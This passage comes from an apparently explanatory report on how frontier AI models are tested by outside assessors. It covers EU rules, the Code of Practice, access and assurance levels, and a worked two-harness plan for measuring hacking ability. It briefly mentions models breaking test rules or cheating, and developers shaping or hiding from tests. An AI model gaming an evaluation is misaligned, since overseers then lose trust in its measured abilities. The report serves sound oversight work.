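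This is a good reply to Bak-Coleman, because readers who can check an assessor's reasoning have less need to trust its motives. It also leads Cotra to question the current emphasis on verifying developers' safety claims. Most of those claims are too vague to verify or disprove, so Cotra would prefer assessors to investigate the important questions about risk directly. Assessors would then need freedom to change their methods as they learned more, which a contract limited to a few agreed claims might not allow.

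Cotra acknowledges that limited staff time and the need for redactions make full transparency impossible. The Hugging Face report included an appendix on methods but not METR's prompts or code. Prompts and code are among the conditions that can most change a result. Assessors usually write their own, and could publish them without the developer's permission if they contain no confidential material.

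## Public rules and test designs that divide control

Contracts between developers and assessors are voluntary. In the European Union, the AI Act also imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

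These general duties don't specify which harness or token budget a test should use. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, is more specific. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the code's safety and security chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices".

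### The voluntary code

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation in the full risk assessment before a release. They can adjust the computing budget, rate limits, harness and tools, and fine-tune the model. At a minimum, the elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could manage, and the test must match how people will use the model, including an equivalent harness. The developer of a model like GPT-6 Astra could not rely on a harness like ARC Prize's standard one, because its customers would have compaction and retained reasoning.

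The teams that run the tests must get adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also get relevant information, such as past test results and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). They must have enough computing budget for long runs and reruns, and engineering support to find bugs or refusals that could artificially lower a score. Outside assessors are entitled to the same resources, and the developer may not store or analyse their inputs or the model's replies without their permission.

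The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most tests. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a minimum, but the wording allows shorter periods. In practice, testers have had far less time, as when Apollo had three days with Astra in September 2026.

A developer can skip the outside assessment if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks that the developer runs itself. If those benchmarks underestimate the model's capabilities, the developer could therefore avoid the outside assessment that might have caught the error. The code requires good elicitation for these benchmarks too, and a margin for measurement error, but the developer applies both rules to itself. It can also go ahead without an outside assessor if it searches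 early and finds nobody qualified, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

The code also applies after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of outside assessors free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version of it with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against assessors who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it. Although an unfavourable result would be most inconvenient for the developer before release, the appendix on assessments in that period has no such time limit.

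### When the Commission runs the test

The European Commission can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets binding rules on what it can demand. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Commission's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026).

The Commission can require access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and to anything the developer's employees can access. It can set a minimum speed and throughput, which would prevent a tight rate limit from cutting a test short. The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation. If necessary, the Commission can order the developer to switch off any logging of the test, which might otherwise let the developer see the tasks and adapt the model to them.

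The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, had objected in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) that the draft set no evaluation period, did not mention model versions without safeguards and did not provide for publishing results. The final rules still set no minimum period and do not cover publication. They don't mention versions without safeguards either, but the Commission could reasonably argue that a model's constant refusals materially impede a test of its abilities.

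The table compares the code with the Commission's access rules on the eight conditions of a test.

| Condition | Code of Practice (voluntary) | Commission's access rules (binding) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Suited to the risk, with some open-ended testing | No rule |
| Model version | Includes the version with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate | Weights and internal access, but no version named |
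| Harness | At least as good as attackers and ordinary users would have | No rule |
| Budget | Enough for long runs and reruns | Minimum throughput, if the Commission sets one |
| Elicitation guidance | System prompt, past results and relevant training data | Whatever employees can access |
| Scoring | Rigorous and reproducible | No rule |
| Access time | 20 business days or more for most tests | A deadline for granting access, but no minimum period |
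| Publication | Normally at most 30 business days' delay, after release | No rule on publishing results |

The gaps in the right-hand column matter less than those in the code, because the Commission can choose its own tasks, harness and scoring. The code's list of information that an assessor must receive doesn't include the harnesses and prompts that a developer's own engineers use. An assessor could argue that these are relevant information, but the duty to share them is much less clear than a carmaker's duty to explain how to switch on a car's special mode for rollers. The code also doesn't specify how to score runs in which a model breaks the rules, a choice that changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold. A developer and an assessor could also disagree widely about what counts as "adequate" computing.

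### Who counts as independent

The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines an independent external assessor as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, wants to turn this definition into a scoring system. Its October 2026 report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, follows a July workshop with experts from 19 organisations. According to the report, participants broadly welcomed the proposal but suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The report gives the AI Office's current views and is not binding.

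Scores make sense because independence is a matter of degree. An assessor that accepts computing credits is less independent than one that pays full price, but much more independent than one whose staff own shares in the developer.

Under binding rules, experts whom the Commission appoints must declare their interests, a requirement missing from the draft. The Commission must consider their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, though a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify them. Uuk points out that the European Medicines Agency looks back three years and the European Food Safety Authority five. But he also proposes letting experts come straight from AI developers until August 2028, because so few other people are qualified. His proposed ban on joining a developer within 12 months after the appointment seems the more urgent protection, because it covers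 assessors who hope for a job at one.

The AI Office has so far only asked questions about embedded assessors. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites proposals for a January workshop on what access these assessors should have and for how long, how to settle disputes over scope, and on what grounds a developer may redact or delay a report. Until the AI Office has answers, contracts like those at OpenAI and Anthropic will govern these matters.

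### Official advice and American law

NIST AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary guidance for developers and assessors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its July 2026 advice partly on it, adopting three principles for test design: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control.

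The network's most useful advice is on comparing models. Assessors should always score different models' answers by the same rules, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose, as OpenAI's playbook also advises. The network also wants assessors to keep full logs, including those of any AI model that graded the answers, and to record the settings they tried and discarded. It recommends preregistration, or agreeing on the experiments and the form of the report before receiving the model.

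All this would make it much easier for outsiders to spot a developer's influence on a test. However, the network's advice is for existing automated tests. The network leaves agentic tests, which have more complicated harnesses, to other documents, though the developer's advice on the harness can matter most in those tests.

American law does little to regulate testing conditions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside assessors took part, but it doesn't require developers to give any outside assessor access. At the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on companies' promises.

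### Levels of access

The code provides for "adequate" access but doesn't define "adequate". To make the term more concrete, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each including everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, outputs and reasoning; checkpoints; a version with fewer safeguards; filters on or off | System prompt, the product's tools, the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 |
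| AL2 | Fine-tuning, sampling settings, the probability of each output token | Settings used when the model runs, detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 |
| AL3 | The model's full internal activity, and custom methods of training it | Architecture of the developer's harness, full reports and transcripts of its tests | More than 20 |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. They think developers can clearly reach AL2 today.

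The extra access at AL2 can save time as well as deepen a test. Suppose an assessor wants to know how often a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question. With outputs alone, the assessor has to ask the question many times and count the correct answers. With access to the model's probabilities, the assessor may get a good estimate from a single reply.

Charnock and colleagues match their levels to the code's mentions of "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" standards. Few assessors get 20 days, so calling AL1 best practice is generous to the industry. Charnock and colleagues also warn that one kind of access can't replace another. A full description of the training data won't reveal a hidden behaviour that only shows up in the model's internal activity, and an assessor with a week can't make much use of the description or of access to that activity.

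It would be better to show assessors the architecture of the developer's harness at AL1, at least when the developer already recommends that harness to customers. At present, an assessor at AL1 learns which tools the product has but sees the harness's architecture only at AL3, because the paper treats it as sensitive intellectual property. In ARC Prize's tests of Astra, changing the harness moved the score by at least 35 points. An assessor could have fine-tuning access at AL2 and still not know about the feature that would help the model most. The levels also leave out the token budget, the scoring rules and publication, so a contract would have to cover those.

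### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by the auditing institute AVERI, instead addresses how much confidence a reader should have in an assessor's conclusions. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice and would be the baseline for all leading developers. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors at this level would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

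METR's 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max presumably belongs near the bottom of this scale, because it relied on OpenAI's unverified assurances. At AAL-4, an auditor could determine whether those assurances were true. Assessments today therefore can't be expected to prove that a developer withheld nothing.

Several of the paper's other proposals concern control over the test. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking the company's. They would state the assumptions behind their conclusions, which would lapse when those assumptions no longer held, such as after a model update. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, as European carmakers could do among 28 national authorities. Another proposal would create a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises company accountants in the United States. This would help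 because an assessor with access to every document could still be incompetent or too friendly with the company.

### A test with two harnesses

Even an assessor with good access needs a way to tell how much of a score comes from the developer's choices. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmation, in which an outsider checks how the developer conducted its own assessment, from robustness assessments, in which the outsider uses different methods. An assessor can combine the two by running the same tasks in its own harness and in the one the developer recommends.

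The plan below tests a model's hacking ability against a capability threshold of 50%. The task counts, threshold and scores are invented.

1. Before receiving the model, the assessor writes down what counts as a success, how it will treat runs that break the rules, and how it will interpret each pattern of results. It gives a dated copy to a regulator.
2. The assessor tunes its own harness on 32 practice tasks. The developer sets up its recommended harness on the same tasks, so it can't complain later that somebody installed it wrongly.
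3. The model then attempts 64 new tasks that the developer has never seen, three times in each harness, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The assessor alternates between the harnesses so that a hosting fault is likely to affect both.
4. As in AISI's budget studies, one set of runs gives the scores at 12.5, 25 and 50 million tokens, provided that nobody tells the model its limit, which might change how it paces itself.
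5. The assessor keeps full logs. The developer stores no record of the tasks or the model's answers.

The score is the share of attempts that succeed. To interpret a gap between the harnesses, the assessor needs to know how large a gap chance could produce. Suppose the difference in success rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. The standard error of the average difference over 64 tasks is

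$$\text{SE} = \frac{32}{\sqrt{64}} = 4 \text{ points}$$

so the usual 95% margin is about 8 points. The assessor therefore decides in advance to treat a gap of more than 8 points as real. It will also call a score "still rising" if the last doubling of the budget adds 3 points or more.

| Pattern | Assessor's harness (12.5m, 25m, 50m tokens) | Developer's harness (same budgets) | Against the 50% threshold |
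|---|---|---|---|
| The two agree | 30%, 33%, 34% | 31%, 35%, 36% | Probably below |
| Developer's scores higher | 30%, 33%, 34% | 46%, 59%, 61% | Above |
| Assessor's scores higher | 45%, 58%, 60% | 30%, 33%, 34% | Above |
| Both still rising | 22%, 30%, 38% | 24%, 33%, 42% | Undecided |

If both harnesses put the model below the threshold, that is the best evidence that it is below, but both may lack the same feature. The assessor should read the failed runs for faults that are easy to fix, and could also have a second team try some of the tasks with a specialised harness or a fine-tuned version of the model. If they find nothing, the developer can reasonably treat the model as below the threshold for now.

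**The developer's setup scores higher.** The 61% result is the one that counts, because an attacker could use the developer's harness or build something like it. With only its own harness, the assessor would have reported 34%. A developer would normally prefer a low score on such a test, so a high one from its own harness is especially credible once the logs have ruled out cheating by the model. The gap between the two harnesses also grows from 16 points to 27 as the budget rises. If the assessor's harness merely wasted tokens, a larger budget should have narrowed the gap, so the harness probably lacks something important. The assessor can look for the cause by adding the developer's features to its own harness one at a time, starting with compaction.

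**The assessor's setup scores higher.** The result that counts is now 60%. The developer's guidance is incomplete for this kind of task, as it was when METR tried Codex in 2025. The assessor should give the developer a fixed period, perhaps three days, to suggest a correction. If the correction works on the practice tasks, the assessor can rerun the test and publish both the original and the corrected score.

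**Both are still rising.** Every score is below 50%, but the last doubling added 9 points in the developer's harness, and another gain of that size would take it from 42% to 51%. The assessor should continue the unfinished runs to 100 million tokens. If it can't, it should report 42% as a lower bound and say that the test was inconclusive. A developer following the Code of Practice would have to leave a safety margin for under-elicitation, and with a 10-point margin this model would already count as having reached the threshold.

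Taking the higher of two scores favours lucky results. If the two harnesses were equally good, this rule would inflate the score by about 1.6 points on average. That is a small error on the cautious side when the test measures a dangerous ability, but it would be harder to accept in a contest between companies' models.

### Cost, security and delay

The plan's 384 runs would cost $3,840 at $10 each, the average AISI paid with the same token limit. That is probably less than the cost of the staff time to build the tasks and read the logs. Some tests are far more expensive, and the international network does not specify what an assessor with little money should cut first. One sensible saving is to try the second harness on fewer tasks. With 16 tasks, the margin doubles to 16 points, which is still small enough to detect a gap of 27 points. Dropping the second harness would save more but leave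 the assessor with no way to notice the gap.

Security is a more serious objection. An assessor with a less restricted model could misuse it, and one that works for several developers might carry one company's secrets to another. Even the probabilities of output tokens can reveal details of a model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues reply that assessors can do much of their work through an API, so the model never leaves the developer's servers, and that other industries protect sensitive material with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and separation of duties. The two-harness plan needs only AL1 and the developer's harness. If the harness is secret, the developer can run it on its own machines.

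The developer would then handle the secret tasks without logs that might show an assessor misusing the model. The assessor's worry about exposing the tasks and the developer's worry about misuse are both legitimate. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to record who connects and when, while the assessor's full logs go to a regulator or another third party that can open them if anyone suspects misuse. The assessor should still retire any task that has passed through the developer's machines, because an agreement not to look is weaker protection than a technical barrier.

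Delay is the objection most likely to persuade a developer with a launch date. At the full token limit, the plan would use 19.2 billion tokens. With a rate limit of a million tokens a minute, that would take 13 days, which fits into 20 business days but not into the one week that some assessors get. The developer could cut the time to just over three days by raising the rate limit to four million tokens a minute, which would leave more time to read the logs.

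Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may change a lot in 20 business days, leaving the assessor to test a version nobody will use. The assessor could start with a late checkpoint while the developer finishes its own work, then repeat 16 of the tasks on the final version. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the assessor has to run the full test again. A developer that wants to avoid this can stop changing the model earlier.
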